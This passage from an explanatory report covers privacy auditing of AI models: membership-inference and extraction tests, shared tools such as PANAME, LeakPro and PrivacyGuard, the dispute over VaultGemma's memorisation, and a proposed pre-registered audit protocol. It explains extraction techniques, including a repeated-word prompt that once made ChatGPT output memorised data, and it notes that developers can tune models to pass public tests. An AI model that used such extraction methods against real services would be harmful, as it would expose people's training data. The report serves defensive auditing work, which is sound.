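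Without proof that the listed records produced the weights, the provider could leave the most sensitive records off the list. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that starts with such a proof, but notes that proving how a model was trained is substantially harder than proving that it produced a given answer.

The alternative is a proof that the model was trained with differential privacy, of the kind Bellet describes. One of the nine certification schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed provides such a proof. According to Liang and colleagues, these proofs can take around 100 hours even for CIFAR-10.

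The proof also relies on each person having only one record. If a patient's file appears ten times, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record gives that patient a weaker guarantee of ε = 10. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, so the provider could prove that no two records share a signer. They have not yet worked out how to do this efficiently.

### Why updates call for new audits

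A new filter leaves the weights unchanged, so the auditor only has to test the live service again. New weights need a new leakage test, and the auditor should compare them with the old ones, because two versions together can reveal more than either does alone.

Michel and colleagues explain this with averages. Suppose an organisation publishes the average age of its 100 members, which is 50, and later the average for 110 members, which is 51. The ten new members must have an average age of (110 × 51 − 100 × 50) / 10 = 61. Someone looking for a particular new member's influence can then search among 10 people instead of 110. If they have only the latest average, the search gets harder each time the organisation adds members, but if they have the averages from just before and just after the person joined, later updates don't make it harder.

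Neural networks behave similarly, though less exactly. Michel and colleagues trained a simple classifier of clothing photographs with DP-SGD at ε = 8, in 2, 5 or 10 phases, and released a version after each phase. In each of 1,900 runs, they inserted a canary in one chosen phase with probability one half. Of the attacks they compared, only the one that used the weights from just before and just after the canary's phase kept giving a lower bound on ε above zero as the number of versions grew. Comparing the losses of the same two versions gave weaker bounds, and LiRA, which used only the final version, also did worse.

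The attack works best when the auditor knows which update may have added the record. Outsiders sometimes know this too, for example from the date someone subscribed to a service. The advantage shrinks if the provider keeps training on the same record in later phases. The experiments also used much smaller models than those behind chatbots. But anyone can usually still download the old weights of an open model, so its auditor should assume that attackers have every version.

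## Shared test software: PANAME and similar tools

Two audits of exactly the same model may not be comparable, because auditors who write their own test code can get different results from the same weights. Several organisations have published shared software to reduce this problem. The newest is PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), a library that CNIL and its French partners ANSSI, PEReN and Inria released in December 2026.

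### From research code to a public library

When the partners launched the project in June 2025, CNIL named three obstacles that kept companies from using published privacy attacks: scattered research, code that was not ready for production, and the lack of a common framework for coding the tests. Without such a framework, results are hard to compare, because two teams that both report running the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) may have used different numbers of reference models, different non-members and different thresholds.

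The partners planned 18 months of work. PEReN was mainly responsible for writing the library, ANSSI contributed its knowledge of cyberattacks, the Inria-led research project IPoP provided scientific direction, and CNIL managed the project and its legal side.

In early 2026, CNIL invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to try the library on their own models, without payment, and about thirty companies did. CNIL calls their feedback very positive and says they suggested improvements, but it does not appear to have published any leakage figures from the trial. The trial is therefore evidence that companies can run the library, but not that it finds leaks.

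The trial also had a legal basis that later users may lack. CNIL treated the tests as scientific research, which the GDPR presumes to be compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data. In return, participants had to work in a secure environment, limit access to authorised staff and base no decision about any individual on the results. A company that runs PANAME as a routine compliance check may not be able to claim that it is doing research, so it would probably need another justification.

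The partners announced the first public version of PANAME, which is open source, on 7 December 2026, and CNIL put it online the next day. According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME*, it covers membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction, with black-box or white-box access. CNIL expects companies to build the tests into their development process, researchers to use them as common protocols, and regulators to use them as a technical reference.

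### One model through the five steps

Every PANAME audit follows the same five steps. Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier on 40,000 patient records to predict which patients will return within 30 days. It held back 10,000 other records, chosen at random. A membership audit could go as follows.

1. **Connect to the model.** The hospital loads the classifier through the connector for PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks. PANAME can now submit a record and read the prediction.
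2. **Set up the data.** The hospital draws 10,000 members at random from the training records and uses the 10,000 records it held back as non-members. Chance alone decided which records it held back, so the two groups should not differ systematically in content.
3. **Run the test.** For each record, the software checks how much probability the model gives to what really happened. Suppose one patient did return, and the model had put the probability at 98%, while reference models trained without that patient's record typically put it at 70%. The gap suggests that the record was in the training data.
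4. **Compute the risk metrics.** At a strict threshold, the test flags 240 members and 10 non-members, a true-positive rate of 2.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the same rate holds for all the training records, the test would identify about 960 patients.
5. **Produce the report.** The hospital adds the results to the file in which it documents whether the model counts as anonymous. With 960 patients exposed, it would be hard to argue that the model does.

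The third step can require reference models as well as software. Training these models is easy for the hospital's small classifier but rarely feasible for a large language model. CNIL asked applicants to the trial whether they could supply reference models alongside the audited one and, if not, whether the main obstacle was computing power, code or incompatible software.

### What the three connectors can return

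The first version has connectors for OpenAI-style APIs, GGUF files and PyTorch classifiers. The information they can return depends largely on the format and the server behind it.

| Connector | What it can return | Tests this allows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-style API | Generated text and, from some servers, probabilities for a few likely tokens | Extraction, and membership tests that need only text | Gradients, and usually the loss on a record the auditor supplies |
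| GGUF file | Generated text and, in principle, the probability of every token in any text | Extraction, and membership tests based on the loss | Normally gradients |
| PyTorch classifier | Class probabilities and the loss, plus activations and gradients if the tester holds the model | Membership inference, attribute inference and model inversion | Generated text, so there are no passages to extract |

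Many other companies' services accept requests in OpenAI's API format, and so do programs for running a model on one's own server. Some of those programs return the probability of each token in a text the user supplies, which most commercial services do not. With the same connector, a model's owner may therefore be able to run a full membership test, while an outside auditor can run little more than an extraction test.

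GGUF is a file format for running language models on ordinary computers. An auditor with the file can test the model offline. But programs that run GGUF files do not usually compute gradients, so a gradient test would normally need the original weights in another format. GGUF files also often contain compressed weights, which may leak less than the originals.

Users can write additional connectors. A company with an image generator would probably have to write its own, since none of the first three works with that kind of model.

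### Who the other tools are for

One of PANAME's earliest predecessors was *ML Privacy Meter* (2020), from a laboratory at the National University of Singapore. It measures what a model leaks through its predictions and its parameters, and its developers already presented it as an aid to complying with data protection law. They also hoped that realistic measurements of risk would let companies avoid unnecessary protection and so deploy more accurate models.

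ML Privacy Meter is designed for users who can train models as well as query them. Its documentation, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, explains how to plug in a custom training script. The example script trains an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about seven seconds on one GPU. At that speed, training 256 reference models, the top of LiRA's usual range, would take about half an hour.

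Sweden's LeakPro covers more situations. AI Sweden, the national AI centre, developed it from 2023 to 2025 with partners including the drug company AstraZeneca and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. According to AI Sweden's *LeakPro 1*, it tests trained models for membership inference and reconstruction, through an API or with white-box access. It also tests synthetic data and federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together by exchanging updates instead of records. Here the attacker may be a participant or the server that combines the updates.

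LeakPro's worked examples are narrower than this list. The copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists four: predicting the length of a hospital stay, masking names in text, camera surveillance and predicting the properties of molecules. Membership inference runs on all four, attacks on federated learning on three, attacks on synthetic data on two, and model inversion on none.

The second phase, which runs from November 2025 to November 2027, extends LeakPro to large language models and to diffusion models, which generate images. The project has a budget of 28 million kronor, about half of it from the Swedish innovation agency, according to Vinnova's *LEAKPRO II* (2025). AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2* also describes plans to link test results to measures of harm, for use in the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. A true-positive rate doesn't measure harm, and identifying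 1% of a clinic's patients is much worse than identifying 1% of a shop's customers. The harm measures are still only planned, and it is unclear whether a single scale could compare a leaked diagnosis with a leaked address.

Meta's PrivacyGuard (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) is more clearly a tool for engineers. The library runs several membership attacks, including LiRA and RMIA, and tests whether language models reproduce training text or fill in masked personal details. It also converts attack results into bounds on ε.

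| Tool | Main tests | Access assumed | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Privacy Meter | Membership inference | Predictions or parameters, and often the ability to train reference models | Developers checking compliance |
| LeakPro | Membership inference and reconstruction, plus attacks on federated learning and synthetic data | API or white-box | Developers and legal experts |
| PrivacyGuard | Membership and label inference, extraction, reconstruction of masked details, bounds on ε | Model scores and known members; reference models for the strongest attacks | Engineers and researchers |
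| PANAME | Membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction | Black-box or white-box, depending on the connector | Companies, researchers and regulators |

All four are most useful to someone who already has the model and its training data.

### The same software can give different answers

Melis and colleagues showed on public data how much audit results depend on the settings. They trained eight image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and used seven as reference models to audit the eighth. LiRA reached an AUC of 0.607 when it used both reference models trained with each image and those trained without it. The AUC fell to 0.530, barely better than guessing, when LiRA used only those trained without the image. RMIA reached 0.567 with three reference models. Describing the method in an audit report only as "LiRA, using PrivacyGuard" would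 therefore omit the choice of reference models, which can decide whether the model seems to leak.

The ε values need even more care. Melis and colleagues describe PrivacyGuard's "empirical epsilon" as a lower bound, but one of the tool's two methods for calculating it uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That method also tries about 200 thresholds and reports the highest result. In the RMIA test, with the threshold set to flag 1% of members, the interval for ε ran from −0.75 to 1.76. The smallest ε consistent with this result is zero, so the test does not establish any leakage at that threshold, yet this method would report at least 1.76.

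An engineer who wants a cautious estimate of how bad the leakage might be has some reason to look at the upper end of the range, but an auditor cannot use it to show that a provider broke a promise of ε = 1. If one tool reports the upper end and another the lower end, two audits of the same model can seem contradictory when their results are consistent.

Melis and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of this method. It treats the records as independent, although they all influence the same model. PrivacyGuard therefore offers a second method based on one-run auditing. The tutorial applies it to invented scores for 2,000 canaries, where it tries many numbers of guesses and keeps the highest bound, 5.36. Dorseuil and colleagues have since shown that choosing the best result in this way can overstate ε.

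### Computing the chance of extraction

With token probabilities, PrivacyGuard's extraction test can calculate the chance that a passage appears, so the auditor does not have to request it many times and count. If *q* is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given the text before it, then

chance of seeing the passage at least once in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

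If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 95%, *q* is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 7.7%. One attempt will probably miss the passage, but 38 attempts have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. *q* can be calculated in a single pass through the text, without generating any output. The probabilities must come from the same sampling settings users have, because a different temperature would change *q*.

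Melis and colleagues applied this to the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, and 10,000 e-mails from the Enron collection. They gave the model 50 tokens of each e-mail and tested whether it would produce the next 50. When the model sampled each token from the 40 most likely, a single attempt reproduced 2% of the passages. They calculated that 6.8% of the passages had more than a 1% chance of being reproduced on each attempt, so an attacker who tried many times could extract at least three times as many as a single attempt did.

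Melis and colleagues warn that these rates are sensitive to how researchers select and clean the e-mails. They adopted an earlier study's method but could not be sure they matched it, because that study did not fully describe how it selected e-mails.

### What shared software improves

A common library makes it easier to repeat an audit. If a regulator doubts a company's result, it can run the same version of the software with the same settings on the same records. A large difference in the results would suggest that the model or the data has changed. PrivacyGuard also stores the output of each attack in a standard form, separate from the statistical analysis, so if researchers find a flaw in a method for calculating ε, auditors can recalculate old results without attacking the model again.

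Sharing test software lowers the cost of a first test, especially for small companies that could not turn research papers into working code. It also lets researchers use the same attacks to check defences. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025), for example, describes a plan to use LeakPro to find the most vulnerable records in a public dataset and then measure how well a new defence protects them. Testers must still pay to train reference models, obtain legal advice and prepare the records.

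Shared software can also spread mistakes. If thirty companies use the same library, a bug in it affects all their results in the same direction, whereas a bug in one company's own test affects only that company. Cebere and colleagues found serious errors even in established privacy libraries. Melis and colleagues report that automated tests cover more than 90% of PrivacyGuard's core code. Such tests check that the code does what its developers intended, but they cannot show whether it was right to report the upper end of an interval. Open code at least lets outsiders find these problems. The scientific challenge that PANAME's partners have announced could also help if it includes models whose leakage the organisers already know.

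### What it cannot supply

A software library cannot return values that the provider withholds. An independent researcher with a customer account can download PANAME for free and connect it to a commercial chatbot, but will still face filters and query limits and have no access to loss values. Better software therefore helps outside auditors little unless the rules on what providers must expose also change.

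The auditor also has to supply the members and non-members. The documentation for Oracle's *Privacy Estimation*, a similar tool, explicitly assumes that the attacker has some records whose membership is known, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A hospital auditing its own model has such records, while an outsider usually has to guess which records are members. If the outsider's two groups differ in content, the software will still run all five steps and produce a report in the standard format, which could make a misleading result look reliable.

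Tests can also become outdated. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, recalls that making ChatGPT repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it output data it had memorised. If a provider merely blocks that prompt, a library that keeps using it will wrongly show that privacy has improved. Developers can also tune a model to pass the tests in a public library.

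Keeping up with new attacks takes steady funding and staff. The security firm Trail of Bits built *PrivacyRaven*, an earlier library for testing neural networks, but now lists it as on hiatus. PANAME's original 18-month plan ended the month the library was first released. Its partners plan a workshop for early 2027, but the library will need new attacks and connectors for years after that for regulators to rely on it.

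CNIL warns that a negative result cannot definitively rule out a leak. Data Governance Signal therefore advises companies to record PANAME's results as one part of a risk assessment, not as proof of anonymity.

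## What a standard deployment protocol would specify

Two teams can run almost the same test on the same weights and publish results that seem to contradict each other. This happened with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy and released in September 2025. Google reported no detectable memorisation, but in 2026 three outside researchers reported that the model completed 7.6% of their test passages word for word. A standard deployment protocol would specify in advance how a provider gives authorised auditors access to a deployed model, which records they test and how they report the results.

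### How both reports on VaultGemma can be accurate

Both teams gave the model 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted a continuation as exact if every token matched, and as approximate if it was within 10% of the original.

The main difference was the choice of passages. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) took about 1 million samples spread evenly across Google's training sources. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. They kept only passages whose opening has a single continuation in the Pile, and left out continuations that just repeat themselves. The table shows their results with one attempt per passage.

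| Model | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6% | 21.2% |

(The paper's abstract gives VaultGemma's approximate figure as 12.6%.)

Repetition probably explains most of the gap between the two reports. Language models rarely memorise a passage they have seen only once, and an even sample of web text consists largely of such passages. If a representative sample of a million passages contains no memorised ones, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. Google's dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so its result is compatible with up to about 390,000 memorised passages.

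A model can also memorise text and still meet Google's privacy guarantee. The limit of ε = 2 applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Sinha and colleagues count repeated sequences separately. Their sampling could include a document up to seven times. For seven copies the limit rises to 14, which allows an outcome to be about 1.2 million times as likely with the document as without it. The guarantee gives practically no protection to a passage that appears on hundreds of web pages.

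The outside test has weaknesses too. Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that Google had trained on their passages, and they did not test similar passages that the model had never seen, so nobody can tell how many completions were predictable. At least one was not predictable, because the model completed a cryptographic hash from its first half, which is almost impossible to guess.

VaultGemma completed about 30% fewer passages than Gemma 2, which Diwan and colleagues attribute to differential privacy. Some of the reduction may instead be because VaultGemma is half the size of Gemma 2 and less capable. It scored 39% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, while a recent Gemma model of VaultGemma's size scored 61%. A weaker model will complete fewer predictable passages even without privacy protection.

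Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 prompts to elicit contact details for people with common first names. Two answers matched real people. The researchers acknowledge that this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation, since a model can produce a match by chance when it combines a common name with a real organisation's address format.

An agreed protocol could have required a separate sample of repeated passages, a control group of unseen passages and a fixed number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because five attempts per passage, with some randomness in the output, raised VaultGemma's exact rate from 7.6% to 9.8%. Publishing ε does not replace these details. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models fine-tuned to the same ε with different training settings varied significantly in how much they memorised.

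### Access levels and assurance levels

Several groups have proposed parts of a protocol, mostly for risks other than privacy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels for auditors who test whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack. The last column of the table applies these levels to leakage.

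| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data | Leakage tests this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text output, with filters on or off | Excluded topics and sources, and subjects covered in fine-tuning | Extraction, including of text that the filters hide |
| AL2 | Also log-probabilities, sampling settings and fine-tuning | The same | Membership tests, if the log-probabilities cover text that the auditor supplies |
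| AL3 | Also activations and gradients | A detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the company selected them | Tests on gradients and activations |

Even AL1 would improve on an ordinary customer account, because switching off the filters lets an auditor separate the model's leakage from the system's defences. But none of the levels guarantees a list of members and non-members, so a provider could grant the highest level and still prevent a good membership test by withholding that list.

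Charnock and colleagues also propose at least 20 business days for an evaluation, in line with the EU's code of practice. They report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one week. They found no leading AI company that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires.

An audit's credibility depends on more than access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four assurance levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They range from AAL-1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to AAL-4, where they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best current practice and AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

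An audit can rank high on one scale and low on the other. An auditor who receives a file of loss values can run a strong membership test, but cannot tell whether the provider altered the values. A leakage report should therefore state both the access and the assurance. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers safety and security in general, including the theft of user data. Such theft usually means a break-in rather than memorisation, so an audit could follow the proposal without testing for training-data leakage.

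### Rules on independence

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations of any kind. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". For a membership test, this should mean access to loss values and a reliable list of members, but under this wording a provider could argue that less is sufficient.

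AEF-1 also requires that the provider not control the evaluator and that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules have large gaps. The checklist question on employment covers only staff who work for the provider or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it omits people who have just left or are negotiating a job. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, yet the recorded answer was correctly "No". The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

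Bak-Coleman's criticism is convincing, and a privacy protocol could close most of these gaps by adopting the journal's rule. AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further than the checklist in one respect. Its more than 100 signatories want evaluation organisations to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

### Tests that the provider accepts in advance

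*Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases*, a May 2026 draft, is the only one of these proposals written for privacy leakage. It attributes the VaultGemma dispute to different prompting, although the prompts were much alike. But it correctly identifies the underlying problem, which is that a provider can choose a test that gives a good result, an auditor can choose one that gives a bad result, and neither has agreed to be bound by the other's choice. Medicine responded to a similar problem by requiring researchers to register their plans before a clinical trial.

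The proposed procedure has three steps.

1. When the provider releases a model, it signs a receipt that gives the model's identity, its ε and δ, the unit they protect (such as a sequence, a document or a user) and the training settings behind them.
2. In the same receipt, the provider lists the outside tests it accepts as capable of refuting its claim. Each entry fixes the attacker's knowledge, the way to construct the sample, the maximum number of queries, the permitted scores and the result that would count against the provider.
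3. An auditor who runs one of these tests signs a second receipt. It contains a hash of the provider's receipt, the result and any departure from the registered test.

Software then displays the receipts together, without a score or the word "passed". An extraction result would count only as evidence of leakage, while a suitable test with canaries could give a lower bound on ε. According to the draft, an outsider who has only a finished model like VaultGemma cannot yet obtain such a bound in a way that would bind the provider, and the assumptions behind Zero-Run auditing are too unsettled for this purpose.

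The draft's weak point is that it lets the provider choose the tests. Google could have registered its own test with evenly spread samples, which would have left the result from the repeated passages outside the agreement. The draft relies on readers to notice that a strong test is missing. Experts might, but patients and most customers would not, so a regulator or standards body should set a minimum list of tests.

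### What the standards bodies have issued

Official documents on AI testing are more general. In 2025, NIST outlined a testing and evaluation standard that it planned to draft and hand over to the international standards process. The outline describes a framework for choosing suitable tests rather than prescribing methods, because the methods are changing quickly. A 2026 report published by NIST lists testing methods, security and privacy, and training-data practices among the areas where standards are urgently needed.

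The international bodies ISO and IEC have a technical specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems. According to AI Standards Hub, it sets no exact metrics or thresholds, because these depend on the system. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, has published guidance for outside evaluators, but it excludes adversarial probing, which includes most leakage tests.

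NIST's guidelines on differential privacy, SP 800-226, are more relevant. The pre-registration draft matches its receipt to the guidelines' main topics, including the unit of privacy, the correctness of the algorithm and how an organisation collects its data. The guidelines can help an auditor judge whether a claimed ε means what readers think it means, which would have been useful for VaultGemma.

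The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. Companies don't have to follow them, but a high-risk system that meets an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that standard covers. The Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems mention attacks on confidentiality, so one of these standards could include leakage tests.

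The NIST, ISO/IEC and International Network documents are voluntary, but a law or contract can make a voluntary protocol binding. For instance, a hospital could require an audit under a named protocol as a condition of buying an AI system.

### The fields of a protocol, filled in for a hospital

Existing proposals cover most of the fields a standard protocol needs. The pre-registration draft includes the claim, samples, query limit, test and threshold. Charnock and colleagues add the returned values, the time allowed, and safeguards such as temporary accounts and audit trails. Brundage and colleagues add that a finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.

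Suppose a hospital has the discharge letters of 120,000 patients and wants to fine-tune an open language model to draft new letters. About 2,000 patients have ten or more letters, and doctors have copied much of the text from one letter to the next. Before training, the hospital randomly sets aside 1,000 of these patients and 19,000 of the others. It then trains the model on the remaining 100,000 patients' letters, using differential privacy at ε = 2 per letter, and claims that the finished model is anonymous.

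| Field | What the protocol fixes | Entry for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the provider asserts, and whether it concerns a record or a person | Nobody can tell from the model that a patient's letters were used; all of a patient's letters count together |
| Returned values | The numbers the auditor gets for each input, and which filters are on | The log-likelihood of each letter, with filters off |
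| Version | The weights, instructions and filters under test, and how long they stay fixed | Hashes of all three; no changes for 20 working days |
| Query allowance | The number and speed of requests | 100,000 letters, at 10,000 a day or faster |
| Members and non-members | Who draws the samples, from which list, and which groups need their own sample | The auditor draws 10,000 ordinary patients from the training list and takes all 1,000 frequent ones; the 20,000 patients set aside are the non-members |
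| Test | The score, reference model and software version | A letter's log-likelihood minus its log-likelihood under the original open model; a patient's score is that of the highest-scoring letter |
| Threshold | The cut-off for flagging someone, and the result that refutes the claim | A cut-off that flags 0.1% of 9,000 ordinary non-members; the claim fails if members in either group are flagged significantly more often than the other non-members, at the 1% level |
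| Authentication | Who may connect, from where and until when | Two named auditors, in a secure room at the hospital, with accounts that expire after 20 working days |
| Logging | What each side records | The time, account and index number of each letter, but not its text; both sides keep a copy |
| Report | The figures, disclosures and expiry date that it must contain | Numbers flagged in each group, any change of plan, and the auditors' ties to the hospital over the past four years; expires when the weights change |

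If ordinary patients have two letters on average and frequent ones fifteen, the auditors need to score about 88,000 letters, which leaves some room in the allowance for repeats. Software such as PANAME could run its five steps on these inputs, and the auditors could download the original open model to use as the reference.

Suppose the test gives these results.

| Group | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
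|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 12 of 10,000 | 10 of 10,000 |
| Patients with ten or more letters | 60 of 1,000 | 3 of 1,000 |

The small difference among ordinary patients could easily be chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference among frequent patients, so the claim fails. About 3 of the 60 would probably have been flagged anyway, which leaves about 57 as the effect of training.

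A single sample of members from the whole training list would have missed this. A sample of 10,000 patients would have included only about 100 frequent ones, and the test would have flagged about 6 of them. In total, it would have flagged about 18 members, compared with about 10 non-members in an equally mixed group, and that difference is not significant even at the 5% level.

The hospital may still have reported its ε correctly because, as with VaultGemma, the guarantee and the leak concern different units. A limit of 2 per letter becomes 30 for a patient with fifteen letters, which is practically no limit. The hospital could now remove the copied text, cap the number of letters per patient, and retrain with a guarantee for each patient, but the new weights would need a new audit.

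The original open model may have trained on some of the same text, for instance if a patient had posted a letter online. Because the test subtracts that model's log-likelihood, it could miss text that both models had memorised. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, warn that such overlaps can undermine the privacy of fine-tuning even when it uses differential privacy. The report should therefore limit its conclusion to leakage from fine-tuning.

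### What a common protocol would improve

The clearest benefit of a common protocol is comparability. The most informative part of the outside study of VaultGemma is probably its table of four models, because all four were tested on the same passages and scored the same way. A figure of 7.6% is hard to interpret on its own, but easier to interpret next to 10.7% for another model of the same size. A common protocol would let buyers and regulators make such comparisons between audits by different teams, provided the samples were similar. Comparing results from two hospitals with very different patients would still require caution.

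A protocol would also reduce selective reporting. If the hospital had been free to choose a test afterwards, it could have published only the result for ordinary patients. An auditor looking for attention could have tried twenty subgroups and published the worst result. Registering the groups and the threshold beforehand makes both harder. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a general protocol for AI evaluations, evaluators likewise register a plan and then document and justify any deviation. Registration works best if the auditor must publish every result, because otherwise unwelcome ones can be withheld.

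Charnock and colleagues expect that common standards will also shorten the negotiations over each evaluation. This could save weeks on a leakage test, where the two sides must agree on training records, confidentiality and noise as well as access.

### Objections and replies

Providers may tune their models to a published test, much as the defence by Modi and colleagues lowered an audited ε. Developers of capability tests usually try to prevent this by keeping the test material secret. For example, ANSI (2026) describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data kept out of every model's training set.

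Leakage auditors cannot copy this exactly, because a membership test has to use the provider's own training records. They can instead publish the method but draw the sample only after the provider has committed to the weights and the list of members. The hospital could then prepare for the test only by reducing leakage across all its letters, or by finding a defence that works against that one attack. To guard against such a defence, the protocol could reserve part of the query allowance, perhaps a fifth, for tests the auditor chooses. The report would label those results as exploratory.

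An audit interface also gives attackers a new target. Someone who stole an auditor's account at the hospital could submit versions of a patient's letter with different diagnoses and see which version the model gave the highest probability. Charnock and colleagues point out that log-probabilities can also reveal details of a commercial model's design. Several entries in the table reduce these risks. The interface is available only in a secure room, accounts expire, and the auditor gets one number per letter instead of a full list of token probabilities.

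The hospital could go further and accept only the index numbers of stored letters, so that a thief couldn't test invented versions. But this would also stop the auditors from submitting their own letters. The hospital could also alter the stored text, so the auditors would need to read a random selection of letters under supervision. This restriction is probably worthwhile for a hospital, but for a commercial chatbot, the ability to submit outside records may be worth the extra risk.

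A full protocol would be expensive for small providers. Scoring 88,000 letters takes little computing power, but the audit in the example also needs two auditors for up to four weeks and removes a sixth of the patients from the training data. The pre-registration draft argues that registration adds only a small extra burden, but its example is Google, which had already written a technical report, unlike a clinic with one engineer.

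Requirements should grow with the risk. A clinic whose model only its own doctors can use might give an auditor stored scores for 2,000 patients, produced with free shared software. The clinic would have to report that 2,000 patients are too few to measure a very low false-positive rate. A company that publishes its model's weights should have to do much more, because it cannot withdraw them later. Small providers should not be exempt, since a small clinic's records can be as sensitive as a large hospital's.

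The most serious worry is false assurance. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise, and a privacy certificate would be especially easy to misread. "No memorisation detected" is an accurate summary of Google's test, but a customer could take it to mean that the model cannot reproduce anything from its training data. Leaving out the word "passed", as the pre-registration draft suggests, helps a little, though marketing departments can still add it.

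A better safeguard is to report the test's limits next to its result. The hospital's report could state that the test would probably miss a leak affecting fewer than a certain number of ordinary patients, and that it did not cover extraction or the original model's training data. This would not stop every misreading, but it would give a regulator or journalist grounds to challenge an exaggerated claim. Having no protocol also has drawbacks, because providers already publish reassuring results from tests they chose themselves.

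Finally, a standard could fix methods too early. New attacks appear every few months, so NIST's reluctance to prescribe tests is understandable. But some fields in the table change more slowly than others. Auditors will need loss values, a fixed model version, and reliable lists of members and non-members whichever attack is strongest next year. A standards body could therefore settle the interface and report format now and keep the tests in a separate list that it revises regularly. Old results would stay linked to the test version used, so a provider could not present a pass on an outdated attack as evidence that its model resists a new one.
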